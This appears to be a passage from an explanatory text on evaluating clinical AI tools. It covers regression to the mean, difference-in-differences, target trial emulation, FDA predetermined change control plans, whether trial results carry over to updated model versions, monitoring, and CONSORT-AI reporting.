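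Reusing data from an old trial is valid only if its patients would have the same results today. Nercessian and colleagues list four conditions to check: the patients are similar, the outcome is defined the same way, a high-risk result leads to the same treatment, and clinicians follow the model as often as they did in the trial. They warn that these conditions can change. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, which helps prevent breast cancer, fewer of them will develop the disease than in the old trial.

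The weighted average can also make an update look more beneficial than it is. Suppose MRI prevents 10 advanced cancers per 1,000 women whom both models flag, but only 2 per 1,000 whom Mirai alone flags. The average is 5.7, close to the 6 that the simulated trial was designed to detect, although the women whom only Mirai flags benefit little. A hospital choosing between the two versions needs the results for patients whom only one version flags.

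### Before-and-after studies and regression to the mean

Many hospitals compare results before and after they switch a tool on. This is inexpensive, but it can make an ineffective tool look very beneficial, particularly if the tool selects patients who have recently done badly.

In an invented example, a health system has 10,000 patients with chronic illness. Of these, 8,000 have a 10% chance of going into hospital in any six-month period, and 2,000 have a 40% chance. These risks never change. A new alert flags everyone who was in hospital in the past six months. Nurses call the flagged patients, but the calls have no effect.

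| Usual risk | Patients | In hospital in the first six months, and so flagged | Flagged patients in hospital in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 800 | 320 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

The total number of patients who went into hospital was 1,600 in both periods. Among flagged patients, the number fell from 1,600 to 400, which the health system might announce as a 75% reduction, but 1,200 of the 8,400 patients whom the alert did not flag went into hospital in the second period. Half of the flagged patients had a low usual risk and had been unlucky in the first period. Their return to normal is called regression to the mean.

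A risk score with many inputs would produce a smaller bias in the same direction. Randomisation removes this bias. If nurses had telephoned a random half of the flagged patients, about 200 of the 800 patients in each half would have been admitted to hospital, and the comparison would have correctly shown no benefit from the calls.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers who cannot randomise can at least add a comparison group. Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period, as the largest study of AI scribes did:

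effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

If the death rate falls from 10% to 8% in hospitals that install an alert and from 9% to 8% in hospitals that don't, the alert's estimated effect is a drop of one percentage point. The two groups can start at different rates, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the alert, which researchers call parallel trends.

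Nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years. One earlier year is not enough. Suppose the adopters' usual death rate was also 9%, and they bought the alert after an unusually bad year at 10%. Even without the alert, their rate would have returned to normal and followed the general improvement down to 8%, so the whole estimated effect would be regression to the mean. The method also fails if the adopters hired more nurses in the month they installed the software.

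Among the other methods Jin and colleagues list for non-randomised studies, regression discontinuity suits risk alerts well. If an alert goes off at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19.9% and 20.1% should be almost identical apart from the alert. Comparing their outcomes gives an estimate of the alert's effect, as long as staff cannot see the score and nothing else changes at 20%. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, who may gain less than those at very high risk.

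### Target trial emulation

In target trial emulation, researchers start with the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run and follow it as closely as existing records allow. The table shows the usual protocol elements for a sepsis alert that some wards display and others run silently.

| Protocol element | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose risk score crosses the alert threshold for the first time |
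| Strategies compared | Displaying the alert, or running it silently |
| Assignment | By ward; researchers adjust for differences in patients and staffing |
| Start of follow-up | The moment the score crosses the threshold, in both groups |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days, in or out of hospital |
| Effect of interest | The effect of displaying the alert, whether or not staff respond |
| Analysis plan | Choice of adjustments and handling of missing data, fixed before anyone sees the results |

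Writing this down prevents some common mistakes. Suppose researchers instead compare patients whose alerts staff answered within three hours with all other patients. Of 1,010 patients, 10 die within three hours, before anyone can respond. Staff respond in time to 500 of the remaining 1,000, but the response makes no difference, and 10% of patients die later with or without it. The death rate is 10% with a prompt response (50 of 500) but 11.8% without one (60 of 510), because the second group includes all 10 early deaths. The protocol in the table avoids this error by grouping patients by what their ward displayed.

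An emulation cannot create randomisation, so its result will still be wrong if wards with better nurses displayed the alert first and the records contain no measure of nursing quality. The method is most convincing when hospitals adopted a tool for reasons that had little to do with their patients, such as the date a software contract expired.

### What a change control plan permits

All of these studies describe the version hospitals were using at the time. In the United States, a company can get advance permission for later versions through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition (2025) has the same title and keeps this structure.

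A plan can cover retraining on new data, compatibility with other scanners, or better performance in a particular group of patients. It can also allow automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. The device must stay within its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a program that flags urgent scans into one that makes the final diagnosis.

The company has to set its acceptance criteria in advance and test each update on data that it did not use for training. If an update fails, the company must not release it, though it may repeat the test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

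The FDA also wants each update compared with both the original device and the latest version. Comparison with the original guards against technocreep, the gradual loss of performance over successive updates. But these comparisons measure the device's performance, not patient outcomes. A sepsis model could meet its criteria for sensitivity and specificity while alerting staff at a less useful moment. Under the plan, a company can therefore release an update without showing that the device still provides the benefit found in an earlier trial.

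### When a result carries over to a new version

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a trial provides evidence for the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested, and that applying the result to other combinations requires further evidence and assumptions. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluates TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials. The tool's developers say that a substantive change to the underlying language model, the prompts or the database creates a new version, which each site should revalidate. Yet in one of their own evaluations the database was refreshed every week, so the rule depends heavily on which changes count as substantive.

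*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) calculates what an old trial can show about a new model. For example, a trial might compare an alert that goes off at a predicted risk of 20% with no alert. If the new version alerts only above 30%, the trial already contains the data needed to evaluate it, because patients above 30% received alerts in one group and patients below 30% went without them in the other. If the new version alerts from 10%, no patient in the trial with a risk between 10% and 20% received an alert, so researchers can calculate only the best and worst possible results.

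Those limits can be too wide to be useful. If 5% of patients fall in the untested range, the highest and lowest possible survival rates are at least five percentage points apart, whereas the CONCERN trial found a difference in deaths of only 0.4 percentage points.

The method also assumes that, for the same output, patients do no worse when the model is more accurate, since staff should trust it more. A second assumption is that patients without an alert do as well as they would with no software, which is wrong if nurses are reassured by the lack of an alert and check less often. Investigators can test both assumptions if their trial includes two models of different accuracy, so Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models at once.

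Together, these proposals suggest a workable rule. A result can reasonably carry over to a new version that gives nearly all patients the same output, displays it in the same way, and leads to the same treatment, as with a bug fix or a faster server. If the update flags different patients, investigators need outcome data on those patients. If it changes what staff see or do, they need at least to check how staff respond, and may need a new trial.

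Products built on another company's language model are the hardest to study. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, lists changes in such general-purpose models as a risk to performance. A clinic's tool may behave differently even though neither the clinic nor the product's maker changed anything.

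### What monitoring can and cannot show

Fosset and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring from studies that establish cause. Performance monitoring tracks the model, including its calibration, alert rate and accuracy in different groups, while clinical impact monitoring tracks patient outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay. Both can detect a change, but neither has a comparison group, so they cannot show that the tool caused it.

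A model's accuracy and its effect on patients can change independently. The model may stay accurate while tired nurses stop responding to its alerts, or it may become less accurate without harming patients because doctors have learned which alerts to ignore.

A tool can appear less accurate because it works. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent this in 15. The records will contain 15 correct alerts instead of 30, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% to 15%. If the company then retrains the model on these records, it may assign such patients a low risk and stop flagging them. Keeping the alert silent for a small random group of patients can avoid this, although hospitals may reasonably refuse once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives.

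Monitoring is most useful as a trigger for a new trial. Fosset and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance which warning signs should lead to one.

### Do trial results expire?

The argument that trials come too late rests not only on product updates but also on the fact that patients, treatments and even the definition of a disease can change. Fosset and colleagues say that a shift like the 2016 redefinition of sepsis would cause "catastrophic confounding" in a trial. This overstates the danger for a trial with parallel randomised groups, because a new definition affects both groups at once and so does not confound the comparison. It also makes no difference to a count of deaths. It would be a serious problem for a before-and-after study.

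Their main example of decline is also doubtful. They say that Epic's first sepsis model got worse over time and found only 7% of cases, but its sensitivity in the large external test was 33%. Both figures are poor, but a single test cannot show whether the model deteriorated or never worked well at that hospital.

The opposing argument is that much of a tool's effect comes from how people work with it, which may change more slowly than the software. In Kenya, clinical officers seldom followed the most serious alerts in full, and a more accurate model alone would not have changed that. In MASAI, most of the reduction in workload came from having one radiologist instead of two read most of the mammograms. A later version of Transpara would preserve that reduction if it sent a similar share of mammograms to two readers. The rate of interval cancers is less certain to stay the same, because it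 depends on which women the software selects.

Workflows change too. The IMDRF draft warns that users may come to rely too much on a device or lose clinical knowledge, and that these problems may not appear in early use. A three-month trial could therefore miss a harm that takes two years to develop, even if nobody updates the software.

The objection is strongest for language-model advisers, whose answers can change on every topic at once when the underlying model changes, and weakest for risk alerts whose successive versions flag mostly the same patients. Even a trial that becomes outdated can be worth running if it shows that staff ignore the output or that finding more disease does not help patients, since a new version would have the same problem.

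### What trial reports should state

Readers can judge whether a result still applies only if they know exactly what the investigators tested. CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, and in 2020 an international group published an extension for AI, CONSORT-AI. It adds 14 items, which cover these points:

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | That the trial tested AI, what the tool is for, who uses it, and where it fits in patients' care |
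| Version | Which version the investigators used, and whether it changed during the trial |
| Setting | What each site needed to run the tool, and any local adjustments |
| Input data | Which data the tool accepted, how staff obtained them, and what happened when they were poor or missing |
| People | What part people played in handling the data, and what expertise they needed |
| Output | What the tool produced and how it contributed to decisions |
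| Errors | What mistakes the tool made, or why nobody analysed them |
| Access | Whether and how others can obtain the tool or its code |

The checklist improves how trials are reported, but investigators can follow every item and still choose a poor outcome or a weak comparator. The group also left out systems that keep learning during use, because it found no tangible examples in health care at the time. Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Fosset and colleagues point to separate guidelines for these models, TRIPOD-LLM.

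CONSORT-AI was written to extend the 2010 CONSORT checklist, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated. The new checklist has 30 items, including seven new ones and a section on open science. No revised version of CONSORT-AI appears to have followed, so investigators reporting an AI trial now have to combine the 2025 checklist with the 2020 extension themselves.
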